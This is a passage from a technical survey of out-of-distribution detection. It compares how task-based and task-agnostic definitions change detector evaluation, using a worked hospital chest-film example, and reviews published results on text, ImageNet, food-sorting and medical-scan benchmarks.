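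The task therefore influences the detector in two ways, through the features and through the artificial outliers. The researchers say that the weights also account for dependencies between channels, but a weighted sum can do so only partly. For example, if two channels were always both high or both low in training, a film with one high and one low would be new. Each value would still be ordinary for its own channel, so neither channel's score would drop.

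On the brain scans, the channel method did much better than the autoencoder. For a segmentation network trained on Caltech scans, its AUROC was 0.893 on Stanford scans of the same type, compared with 0.817 for estimating density directly from pixels. With a second collection as the ID data, the channel method's AUROC on Caltech scans was 0.968. The pixel method's was only 0.172, meaning that it usually rated the Caltech scans as more typical than the ID scans.

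Dua and colleagues cluster the features from the layer just before the output by fitting a mixture of $K$ Gaussian distributions, each with its own mean and covariance. An image's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, averaged over several values of $K$ because nobody knows the best value in advance.

Their experiment with hand X-rays also shows that small changes may be hard to detect. The earlier average AUROC of 0.820 includes extreme changes in brightness. The AUROC was only 0.560 when the images were 20% brighter and 0.520 when they were 20% darker. The network predicts a patient's sex, and brightness is of little use for that, so its features may have changed very little.

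### False alarms and missed classes

Task-agnostic detectors tend to raise alarms over changes that don't matter to the hospital. They also tend to miss new classes that differ from known classes only in a small detail.

At the threshold where the channel method accepted 95% of Caltech scans, it flagged about 56% of Stanford scans. If the segmentation network works equally well at Stanford, all of these alarms are unnecessary. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans a week, 300 of them on a new scanner, and its detector flags scans at the same rates. It would flag 168 scans from the new scanner and 35 from the old one. The 168 alarms are correct under the task-agnostic definition, but the radiologists may soon stop paying attention to them.

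Missing a class is an error under both definitions if the archive contains nothing like it, as in the weak results on CIFAR-100 and bacterial DNA. The problem is probably common in medicine because, as Liu and colleagues point out, abnormalities are often subtle and have unclear boundaries, while healthy patients vary widely. A chest film showing tuberculosis may be closer to the average film than a healthy film of an unusually large patient is.

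Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A lower threshold catches more tuberculosis but also flags even more films from the new scanner. The hospital can reduce both errors only by changing what the detector measures.

### How the representation decides which changes count

Suppose two numbers describe each film, border brightness and lung texture, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the archive. A pneumonia film from the new scanner is at (6, 0) and a tuberculosis film is at (0, 2). A detector that measures distance from the average flags the new scanner's film first. If an engineer multiplies the border number by 0.1, the distances become 0.6 and 2, and the detector flags the tuberculosis film first. The Mahalanobis distance would undo this rescaling because it measures each feature relative to its spread, so the engineer would have to remove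 the border number to get the tuberculosis film flagged first.

Leaving out the task's labels removes one source of assumptions, but every detector in this section still depends on a choice like this. A density depends on the coordinates, as we saw earlier, and the compressor and the altered images are both guesses about $p_{\text{out}}$. Reconstruction error depends on how the engineer compares pixels, and a feature distance depends on which differences between inputs the network learned to represent.

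The hospital can use this dependence by training the detector on films with randomly varied borders and contrast, which should make the new scanner's films look more ordinary. Somebody first has to decide that borders and contrast don't affect the diagnosis, which takes knowledge of the task even if the training uses no labels. But a detector trained this way could miss a fault in the old scanner that changes the contrast of every film.

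## How does the definition of OOD change the evaluation?

Testing a detector requires labeling each test input as one it should flag or one it should accept. The correct label depends on the definition of OOD, so the same detector's decisions can have very different error rates under different definitions.

### One detector, five targets

Suppose the hospital tests its classifier and detector on 1,000 films whose correct labels it knows. The detector flags 300 of them.

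| Films | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Usual scanner, classified correctly | 550 | 20 |
| Usual scanner, misclassified | 50 | 10 |
| New scanner, classified correctly | 160 | 80 |
| New scanner, misclassified | 40 | 30 |
| New disease or irrelevant image | 200 | 160 |

Under the task-based definition, only the 200 films in the last row are OOD. The detector flags 160 of them and 140 of the other 800, so its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 17.5%. Under the task-agnostic definition, the new scanner's 200 films are also OOD, so the hit rate is 270 out of 400, or 67.5%, and the false-alarm rate is 30 out of 600, or 5%.

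The hospital could instead require the detector to catch every wrong prediction. There are 290 of these, including every prediction for the films in the last row, because the classifier has no correct answer for those films. The detector catches 200 of the 290 (69.0%) and also flags 100 of the 710 correct predictions (14.1%).

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, compare five ways of labelling a test set. Applied to the hospital's films, they give these results:

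| Test | Films to flag | Films left out | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional OOD detection | new-class | new scanner | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Full-spectrum | new-class | none | 80.0% | 17.5% |
| *Generalized ODIN*'s | new-class and new scanner | none | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| Selective classification with OOD detection | new-class, and misclassified films from the usual scanner | new scanner | 68.0% | 3.6% |
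| Model-specific | new-class and all misclassified | none | 69.0% | 14.1% |

The detector does well on the conventional test partly because the test leaves out films from the new scanner, 55% of which the detector flags.

### Testing for wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should be judged on whether it rejects wrong predictions. If $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for an input $x$, the scope of a classifier $f$ is

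$$D_f=\{x\in\mathcal{X}: f(x)=\Omega(x)\}.$$

Every other input is out-of-model-scope. The scope is specific to one classifier, so the hospital would have to relabel its test set each time it retrained the classifier.

One argument for this target is that covariate shift has no natural starting point. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at double brightness, 55.2% at triple and 37.9% at quadruple. A task-agnostic test needs a cut-off somewhere in this series. With a cut-off at double brightness, the test would label those images as OOD even though the classifier gets most of them right.

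They also argue that perfect OOD detection would not make a system safe. In the hospital's test, a perfect task-based detector would flag the 200 new-class films but miss the other 90 wrong predictions. A perfect task-agnostic detector would flag 240 of the 290 wrong predictions, but also 160 correct ones.

To measure this on real images, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true ID and OOD labels. They tested two networks on 27 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, for a total of 54 scenarios. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the wrong predictions. It caught even fewer when the OOD images were covariate-shifted or adversarial.

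The size of this gap depends heavily on the mix of images in the test. Suppose a classifier is 93% accurate on 10,000 ordinary images. If the tester adds 10,000 new-class images, a perfect OOD detector misses 700 of 10,700 errors, or 6.5%. If the tester adds only 1,000, the detector misses 700 of 1,700 errors, or 41%.

This problem affects the comparison of real detectors less, because every detector faces the same mix. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and found that different ones did best at detecting OOD inputs and at detecting wrong predictions. Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of wrong predictions but did not stand out at detecting OOD inputs. A hospital that chose a detector by its OOD results could therefore miss the one that catches the most wrong predictions.

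What counts as OOD also affects how to train a detector. The classifier misclassifies a few of its training images, which places them outside its scope. Removing these images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the average share of wrong predictions it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

Testing whether a detector flags wrong predictions also has a weakness. A three-class classifier that guesses at random on unreadable films will be right about a third of the time, and the test then treats those correctly guessed films as ones the detector should accept. A radiologist would want the detector to flag every unreadable film.

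### Results for particular classifiers

Averly and Chao's model-specific detection has the same target as out-of-model-scope detection. Their experiments show the problem with treating all covariate-shifted images alike in a test. They set a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, then applied it to shifted images of ImageNet's classes. The table compares a standard ResNet-50 with a large version of CLIP.

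| Shifted images | Network | Classified correctly | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | ResNet-50 | 24.1% | 65.7% |
| Sketches | CLIP | 59.6% | 87.4% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | CLIP | 87.7% | 96.1% |
| Photographs chosen because they fooled a classifier (ImageNet-A) | ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 81.5% |
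| Photographs chosen because they fooled a classifier (ImageNet-A) | CLIP | 70.7% | 91.2% |

A task-agnostic test counts every accepted image in this table as a miss. CLIP therefore looks worse than ResNet-50 on all three sets, even though it classified far more of the images correctly. A full-spectrum test counts every accepted image as a success, which gives ResNet-50 credit for accepting 81.5% of ImageNet-A, although it misclassified all of those images.

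Of the five scores Averly and Chao tested, softmax was best at finding misclassified ordinary images and generally best at finding misclassified shifted ones. No score was consistently best at finding new classes. Their networks are now old, but the larger comparison by Krumpl and colleagues in 2026 also found that softmax detects mistakes much better than nearest-neighbour distance.

Averly and Chao also conclude that a classifier's mistakes on shifted images are easier to detect when the classifier is more robust. They measured how well a detector picks out the shifted images that the classifier got right, using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This score rose with the classifier's accuracy on shifted images. At least part of that trend may come from the metric, because F1 would rise even for a detector that accepts every image, from 0.53 at an accuracy of 36.2%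 to 0.93 at 87.7%.

### Full-spectrum evaluation

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes a full-spectrum test, which adds covariate-shifted images to the ID set and leaves the OOD set unchanged. This test follows the task-based definition more fully than the conventional one does. For ImageNet, the shifted images are corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), renditions (ImageNet-R), and photographs that other researchers collected years later by a procedure similar to the original (ImageNet-V2).

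Zhang and colleagues argue that a system usually withholds its predictions on the images it flags, so if its classifier still works on shifted images, flagging them discards useful predictions.

Most detectors lost more than 10 percentage points of AUROC on near-OOD images in the ImageNet version of this test. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD images and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD images. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662.

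The problem is worse than these figures show, because they average over ordinary and shifted images. The AUROC against a mixed group is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their sizes. The ID side has 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 shifted ones, so the softmax score's near-OOD AUROC against the shifted images alone is about 0.47. Given a shifted image of a known class and an image of a new class, the score was slightly more likely to rank the shifted image as more OOD.

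However, the classifier was right about only 54% of the images on the ID side, compared with 76% in the conventional test. Many of the detector's "false alarms" were therefore on images the classifier got wrong, which a hospital might want flagged.

Training on distorted images with a method called AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC of SHE, a score that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, from 0.612 to 0.697. This was the best full-spectrum near-OOD result at the time. Researchers still use the full-spectrum test. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a variant of ASH, which removes many of a network's activations before scoring, did best on both ImageNet and a 200-class version of it. Standard scores still perform poorly under covariate shift. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), softmax averaged an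 AUROC of 0.634 and energy averaged 0.684 over five shifted OOD sets.

Other researchers count shifted images as OOD. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make a network unreliable, and tests them on shifted images from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, among others. One score could do well on both kinds of test by ranking ordinary images lowest, shifted ones in the middle and new classes highest. The hospital would still have to choose a threshold that either flags the new scanner's films or accepts them.

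### Which metrics suit which detector?

A task-agnostic detector returns only "in" or "out", so AUROC and the rates at a chosen threshold cover everything it does. But they don't show how useful its flags are, because that also depends on how common outliers are. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, reject AUROC for this reason and use average precision instead. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. Average precision is the weighted mean of precision over all thresholds, where the weight is the increase in hit rate at each step.

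Under the task-based definition, 160 of the 300 flags in the hospital's test are correct, a precision of 53%. If only 1% of films were new-class instead of 20%, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 4%, but the AUROC would not change. Average precision is therefore informative only if the test contains a realistic share of outliers, and the hospital may not know what that share is.

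A task-based system also returns a class, and AUROC doesn't measure whether that class is right. Zhang and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy separately, but the two figures can still hide an important difference in how many misclassified films a detector flags. Under the task-based definition, the hospital's detector raises 140 false alarms, 40 of them on misclassified films. Another detector could catch the same 160 new-class films and also raise 140 false alarms, but flag all 90 misclassified films from the known classes.

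| | Hospital's detector | Other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Classifier's accuracy on known classes | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Accepted films with a correct diagnosis | 610 | 660 |
| Accepted films with a wrong diagnosis | 90 | 40 |

The detection rates and the accuracy are identical, but the other detector lets through fewer than half as many wrong diagnoses.

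The open-set classification rate (OSCR) captures some of this difference. For each threshold, it plots the share of known-class inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly against the share of new-class inputs that it accepts. At the threshold above, both systems accept 20% of new-class films. The hospital's system correctly diagnoses 610 of 800 known-class films, or 76.3%, while the other system correctly diagnoses 660, or 82.5%.

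A risk–coverage curve plots the share of accepted inputs that the system gets wrong (the risk) against the share of all inputs that it accepts (the coverage). Both systems have 70% coverage, but the hospital's system has a risk of 12.9% and the other has a risk of 5.7%.

The two curves are useful for different decisions. On the OSCR curve, referring a known-class film to a radiologist has the same effect as misdiagnosing it, because neither adds to the correct diagnoses. The risk is more useful to a hospital that considers a misdiagnosis much worse than a referral. But the risk depends on the share of new-class films in the test. With 20 such films instead of 200, and the same rates, the risk of the hospital's system would fall from 12.9% to 8.1%, while the OSCR curve would stay the same.

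### When the test outliers are not new

Even with suitable labels and metrics, a test can be far too easy. In the previous version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, some classes appeared in both the training and test outliers, so detecting those classes was ordinary supervised classification. The newer version uses separate outlier classes for training, choosing settings and testing.

However, separate classes are not always enough. In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with and without outlier exposure and tested them on classes missing from the training outliers. The table gives the energy score's hit rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over 100 random splits.

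| ID classes | OOD classes | Same original image collection? | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | yes | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | yes | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Part of CIFAR-100 | Rest of CIFAR-100 | yes | 34.1% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | no | 60.7% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | no | 33.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | no | 57.4% | 96.8% |

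Outlier exposure helped greatly when the outliers came from a different collection and much less when they came from the same one. This is probably because the networks learned to recognise the collection, as Bitterwolf and colleagues' OOD output seemed to do.

The networks had also trained on ImageNet, from which Tiny ImageNet takes its classes, so those classes were not new to the networks even without outlier exposure, as in Li and colleagues' comparison.

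Ahmed and Courville had raised a similar concern about benchmarks that use a different data set as the outliers, and had shown that trivial methods could do reasonably well on them. In their view, a test should measure only semantic shift, and the task determines which shifts are semantic. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but an object recogniser should still identify it.

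One proposal is to remove one class from a data set, train a classifier on the rest, test whether it detects the missing class, and repeat this for every class. The ID and OOD images then come from the same source. The proposal also includes harder versions with closely related classes, such as six kinds of spider. Zhang and colleagues object that splitting one data set leaves fewer classes on each side, which makes the test less realistic. As a compromise, they include at least one near-OOD set from the same source as the ID images.

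### When the test outliers are not out

OOD test sets can also contain ID objects. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that most of the sets then used with ImageNet had severe problems, and that in some of them more than half of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class. Ahmed and Courville point out that Tiny ImageNet has dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet before using it with CIFAR-10.

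This error can give the better detector a lower score. Suppose half of the "OOD" images show ID objects. A perfect task-based detector scores those images like any other ID images, so it separates them from the ID set no better than chance. Its AUROC is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75$. A detector that only recognises which dataset an image came from, perhaps by its compression, could score 1.0.

*In or Out?* introduced NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. Its creators checked each image for ID objects. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD as another manually curated set, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. NINCO remains in use, for example in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026). Results on the older, unchecked sets should carry less weight.

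### Choosing a threshold without seeing the test outliers

A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but the hospital still has to find it. Some researchers use the test outliers to choose thresholds or other settings. Zhang and colleagues criticise this because it makes results too optimistic.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured how much the data used to choose a monitor's threshold matters when the monitor's target is wrong predictions. They paired 24 monitors with nine threats each, including new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. They chose the threshold for each of the 216 pairs in four ways, using ordinary data alone or adding examples of the tested threat, the other eight threats, or all nine.

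Thresholds were best when set using ordinary data plus the threat in the test, so these results don't show how a monitor will cope with an unexpected threat. Adding the other eight threats did not solve the problem. With a suitable criterion, ordinary data alone did better on one overall measure and about equally well on another. Dang and colleagues suggest that unrelated threats spread the scores too widely for one threshold to suit the threat in the test.

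The criterion for a good threshold matters too. At first they maximised the F1 score, and in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting threshold rejected every input. If 90% of the tuning inputs are wrong predictions, rejecting everything gives an F1 score of 0.95. They got more balanced thresholds with the geometric mean

$$\sqrt{H\,(1-A)},$$

where $H$ is the hit rate and $A$ the false-alarm rate. It is zero for a detector that rejects everything, because $A$ is then 1.

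A detector's threshold is often set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. This requires no outliers, but the inputs used to set the threshold depend on what the detector is meant to detect. Averly and Chao compared accepting 95% of all ID images with accepting 95% of the ID images that the classifier got right. The second threshold was stricter, so every score let through fewer new-class images. The softmax score improved the most and performed about as well as more advanced methods, so the choice of ID images also affected how the scores ranked.

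Either version holds only while the ordinary inputs stay the same. The hospital's detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% on films from the usual scanner, but the rate rises to 17.5% under the task-based definition, which also counts the new scanner's films as ordinary inputs.

### Cross-validation with whole classes held out

A single choice of test classes can favour one detector by chance. Cross-validation reduces this risk by dividing the data into several parts, or folds, and testing on each in turn. The usual random division does not work with outlier exposure, because it puts images of the same OOD class in both training and testing.

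Urrea-Castaño and colleagues' method, DCV-ROOD, therefore splits ID images so that every fold has the same class proportions, but assigns each OOD class as a whole to one fold. A hospital using five folds for ten rare diseases would train with eight of the diseases as outliers and test on the other two, then repeat this until it had tested on all ten.

When classes are related, DCV-ROOD takes some OOD classes from every broader group. If the ID classes are dog breeds, for example, a test with only birds as outliers is too easy. DCV-ROOD also includes every known subtype of an ID class in each fold. Otherwise, a detector trained on cocker spaniels and labradors might flag a shih tzu as OOD, even though "dog" is one of the task's classes.

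To check DCV-ROOD, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues first compared eight detectors over 100 random splits and recorded which pairs differed significantly. They then ran DCV-ROOD ten times. Using the hit rate at 5% false alarms and a significance level of 0.1, it reported a difference in an average of 9.9 of the ten runs for pairs that had differed significantly over the 100 splits, and in an average of one run for pairs that had not.

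The 100 splits used the same image collections as DCV-ROOD, so this agreement shows that the method gives stable comparisons on those collections, but not whether a detector has learned to recognise which collection an image came from. To test for that, the hospital would need to use all the outliers from one source, such as another hospital's archive, only for testing.

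## Which kinds of change does each detector catch?

An average over many OOD sets can hide that a detector catches every film from a new scanner but misses every new disease. Several studies test these two kinds of change separately. Most compare scores that use task labels with scores that do not, so they mainly show which information helps detect each kind of change. The studies of text, ImageNet and medical scans below date from 2021 to 2024 and are best read as history, since they tested networks that are now old.

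### Style and subject in text

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) applies Ren and colleagues' split between semantic and background features to text. In a movie review, "best" is a semantic feature ($x_S$) because it depends on the label, and "movie" is a background feature ($x_B$). A change in the background features is a covariate shift.

If the two parts are independent and the background is the same for every label, the background cancels out of a perfect classifier's predictions:

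$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(x_S\mid y)\,p(x_B)\,p(y)\propto p(x_S\mid y)\,p(y).$$

The density $p(x)=p(x_S)\,p(x_B)$ depends on both the semantic part $x_S$ and the background part $x_B$. Suppose each part is a single number with a standard deviation of 1. Two equally common classes have semantic means of $-2$ and 2, and the background mean is 0. An input at (2, 3) has an unusual background, but the classifier is still 99.97% confident about its class. Its density is 90 times lower than at (2, 0). At (0, 0), where a new class might lie, the confidence is only 50%, but the density is less than 4 times lower than at (2, 0). A confidence score therefore flags only the input at (0, 0), while a density score flags the input at (2, 3) first.

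Arora and colleagues tested this on real text. They trained RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, to classify the ID texts and used its maximum softmax probability as one detection score. For the density score, they trained GPT-2 on the same texts and used its perplexity, which is high when the model predicts the next word badly. The table gives the AUROC for 7 of their 14 pairs of data sets. The last column shows how the classifier's accuracy on the OOD texts differs from its accuracy on ID texts, in percentage points.

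| ID texts | OOD texts | Softmax | Perplexity | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five topics | News, 36 other topics | 0.789 | 0.602 | no correct class |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, ten other classes | 0.888 | 0.754 | no correct class |
| Movie reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.575 | 0.987 | +0.6 |
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.671 | 0.779 | −0.1 |
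| Business reviews (Yelp) | Movie reviews (SST-2) | 0.859 | 0.989 | −9.3 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs, other genres (MNLI) | 0.756 | 0.967 | −12.2 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs, another source (RTE) | 0.765 | 0.680 | −8.3 |

Softmax did better on both pairs with new classes. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with background shift, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.67 for softmax. The exception is the last row.

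Which score is better depends on the definition of OOD. The classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on its own test set, so a task-based detector should accept those reviews. By that standard, the softmax score's 0.575 is close to the ideal of 0.5, and most of perplexity's detections are false alarms.

RoBERTa and GPT-2 differ in architecture and pre-training as well as in how they score texts, so the comparison is confounded. Model size also affects the results. A RoBERTa model about three times as large did much better at detecting a background shift from IMDB to Yelp, but its result on new news topics hardly changed. Arora and colleagues suspect that the larger model had learned some background features.

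### The same network before and after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues avoided much of this confound by applying the same distance scores to RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning (further training on the ID task). They used four pairs of data sets with covariate shift (movie reviews and toxic comments) and four with new classes (news topics and requests to dialogue systems). The table gives the average AUROC.

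| Detector | Covariate shift | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, after fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Nearest neighbour, before fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour, after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance, before fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance, after fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Fine-tuning made new classes easier to detect and covariate shift harder to detect, even with the nearest-neighbour score, which uses no labels of its own.

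During fine-tuning, the features seem to lose general information about the text, such as its length. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens (words or parts of words) and SST-2 reviews only 19, so length alone would separate most of them. As RoBERTa was fine-tuned on SST-2, sentence length became harder to predict from its features, and the detector became worse at recognising IMDB reviews.

Those two trends could be a coincidence, so Chen and colleagues also tried training methods that preserve more of the original features. The most effective one trains only the output layer at first, then the whole network. With the Mahalanobis detector set to accept 95% of ID texts, this method reduced the share of covariate-shifted texts the detector accepted from 81% to 60%, but raised the share of new-class texts from 34% to 42%. With the original features, the detector accepted 30% of covariate-shifted texts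 and 71% of new-class texts.

Their detector, GNOME, uses both networks. It standardises the Mahalanobis distance from each network, using that distance's mean and standard deviation on ID texts, and averages the two results. Across the eight pairs, it accepted about 8 percentage points fewer OOD texts than the best earlier method. That is an improvement for a task-agnostic detector, but in half of those pairs a task-based detector should accept every text.

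*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) reports even stronger results for RoBERTa without fine-tuning. The ID texts were posts from 20 online newsgroups, and one of the OOD sets was RTE. When the detectors accepted 95% of ID posts, the one using the original network accepted no RTE texts, while the one using the best fine-tuned network accepted 24.8%. The paper classifies the change from newsgroup posts to RTE as semantic shift, but the source and style of the texts change along with the classes.

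When both groups came from the same news collection and only the classes differed, the result reversed. Fine-tuning raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.816 to 0.925 and the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.550 to 0.877. Even before fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis score used class labels to compute an average for each class, but this did not make up for using features from a model that had not been trained to distinguish the classes.

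### Repetition and small edits

Perplexity can also fail badly on covariate shift. Arora and colleagues tested detectors trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When they added "and true is true" five times to the first sentence, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.516. A language model predicts repeated phrases easily, so the altered text looked more typical than the original. Similarly, house numbers can look more typical than CIFAR-10 images to an image model trained on CIFAR-10.

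On HANS, a set of sentence pairs written from templates, perplexity reached 0.983 and softmax only 0.550. The classifier had learned to treat shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from the other. The HANS pairs share many words, so the classifier was confident even when it was wrong.

Some of their other tests contain no OOD inputs under the task-based definition. In one, people made small edits to IMDB reviews to reverse their sentiment. Arora and colleagues call this semantic shift, but each review's correct label is still "positive" or "negative". The AUROCs of 0.637 for softmax and 0.535 for perplexity therefore don't show that either score misses new classes.

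### New classes and altered photographs

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared image detectors on the usual tests for OOD detection and for open-set recognition. The OOD tests used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and six other data sets as outliers. Every detector used a classifier, so the comparison does not cover task-agnostic models. Methods that did well on one kind of test usually did well on the other. The maximum logit had an average AUROC of 0.944 on the OOD tests and 0.903 on the open-set tests, and outlier exposure raised these to 0.986 and 0.936.

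Wang and colleagues separated covariate shift from new classes, using ImageNet as the ID data. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit for three ResNet-50 networks. Two were trained with outlier exposure, one using photographs of places and the other using YFCC15M, a varied collection.

| Training | Corrupted photographs | Paintings and other renditions | New classes, easy | New classes, hard |
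|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Outlier exposure, places | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Outlier exposure, YFCC15M | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

All three networks detected renditions of known classes about as well as new classes, or better, so the pattern from text doesn't hold for every classifier score. Paintings and cartoons change features that the classifier relies on, and a standard ResNet-50 misclassified most of them in Averly and Chao's tests. By contrast, the sentiment classifier's accuracy and confidence barely changed on business reviews.

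Wang and colleagues conclude that outlier exposure struggles at this scale. But for a task-based detector, the network trained with places as outliers looks slightly better than the one trained without outliers, because it detects more new classes and raises fewer alarms on known ones. On a data set of bird species, however, the same kind of training lowered the AUROC for easy new classes from 0.88 to 0.79. The researchers attribute outlier exposure's success on CIFAR-10 to training outliers whose features resembled those of the test outliers.

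They also recorded the largest activation in each of four stages of a CIFAR-10 network to see where each change appears. Left-out CIFAR-10 classes looked much like ID images in the early stages and differed only later. House numbers differed strongly in the early stages but became more similar to ID images later. Scores based only on the last layer may therefore miss some low-level differences.

### From similar foods to unrelated photographs

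A newer comparison varies how much the outliers differ from the training data. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) introduce 3.1 million photographs of objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. They trained classifiers on four tasks, from 7 classes of almond product to 324 classes of food, and tested 22 post-hoc scores on four groups of outliers. Near-OOD images show other foods, and far-OOD images show non-food objects such as glass and stones. The extreme group contains unrelated photographs from public data sets, and the synthetic group imitates camera faults and corrupted data. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the four tasks and two network designs.

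| Score | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.799 | 0.859 | 0.810 | 0.777 |
| Energy | 0.776 | 0.847 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.823 | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.897 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.940 |
| GRAM | 0.881 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Feature-based scores improved as the outliers became less like food, apart from a small drop on the synthetic images. Energy did worse on unrelated photographs than on other foods. A classifier can produce large logits for a landscape, even though the landscape's features are far from those of any almond. GRAM, which also uses earlier layers, performed best in every group.

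Even GRAM would be risky in a factory. When it accepted 95% of ID images, it also accepted 36% of near-OOD images and 20% of far-OOD ones. Krumpl and colleagues argue that the 5% of good food rejected at this setting is too much for a factory to throw away. When GRAM accepted 99% of ID images, it accepted 55% of near-OOD images and 37% of far-OOD ones. In the almond task, one network with GRAM accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts at the 95% setting.

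The ranking may not apply elsewhere. These photographs all have the same blue background and lighting, which Krumpl and colleagues think makes the features more regular and favours scores based on them. On ImageNet's near-OOD images, GRAM did much worse than softmax. The network design also matters, since GRAM's error at the 99% setting was more than twice as high with a transformer as with a ResNet. Methods with adjustable settings could also be tuned on six classes of non-food outliers, and a factory might not have such examples.

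### New scanners, patients and body parts

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, tested detectors on scans instead of photographs. One network marked lung nodules in chest CT scans, and another marked a type of tumour called vestibular schwannoma in brain MRI scans. The detectors used different sources of information:

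- Softmax entropy measures the segmentation network's uncertainty, and G-ODIN changes the network's output layer to get a better uncertainty score.
- SVD summarises the network's features and measures the distance to the nearest training scan.
- MOOD-1 trains separate networks to find artificial anomalies pasted into normal scans.
- The researchers' own baseline ignores the network. It counts how often each brightness level occurs in a scan and compares this histogram with those of the training scans.

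The table gives the FPR95 for six of the 13 tests. FPR95 is the share of OOD scans the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID scans.

| Change | Entropy | G-ODIN | SVD | MOOD-1 | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, other scanners | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| CT, COVID-19 patients | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| CT, abdomen instead of chest | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
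| CT, head instead of chest | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| MRI, other scanners | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| MRI, a different brain tumour | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Among the methods not designed for segmentation, G-ODIN had the best mean FPR95, at 0.59. The two methods designed for segmentation had 0.31 (SVD) and 0.38 (MOOD-1). The histogram baseline had 0.25, although it uses neither labels nor a neural network.

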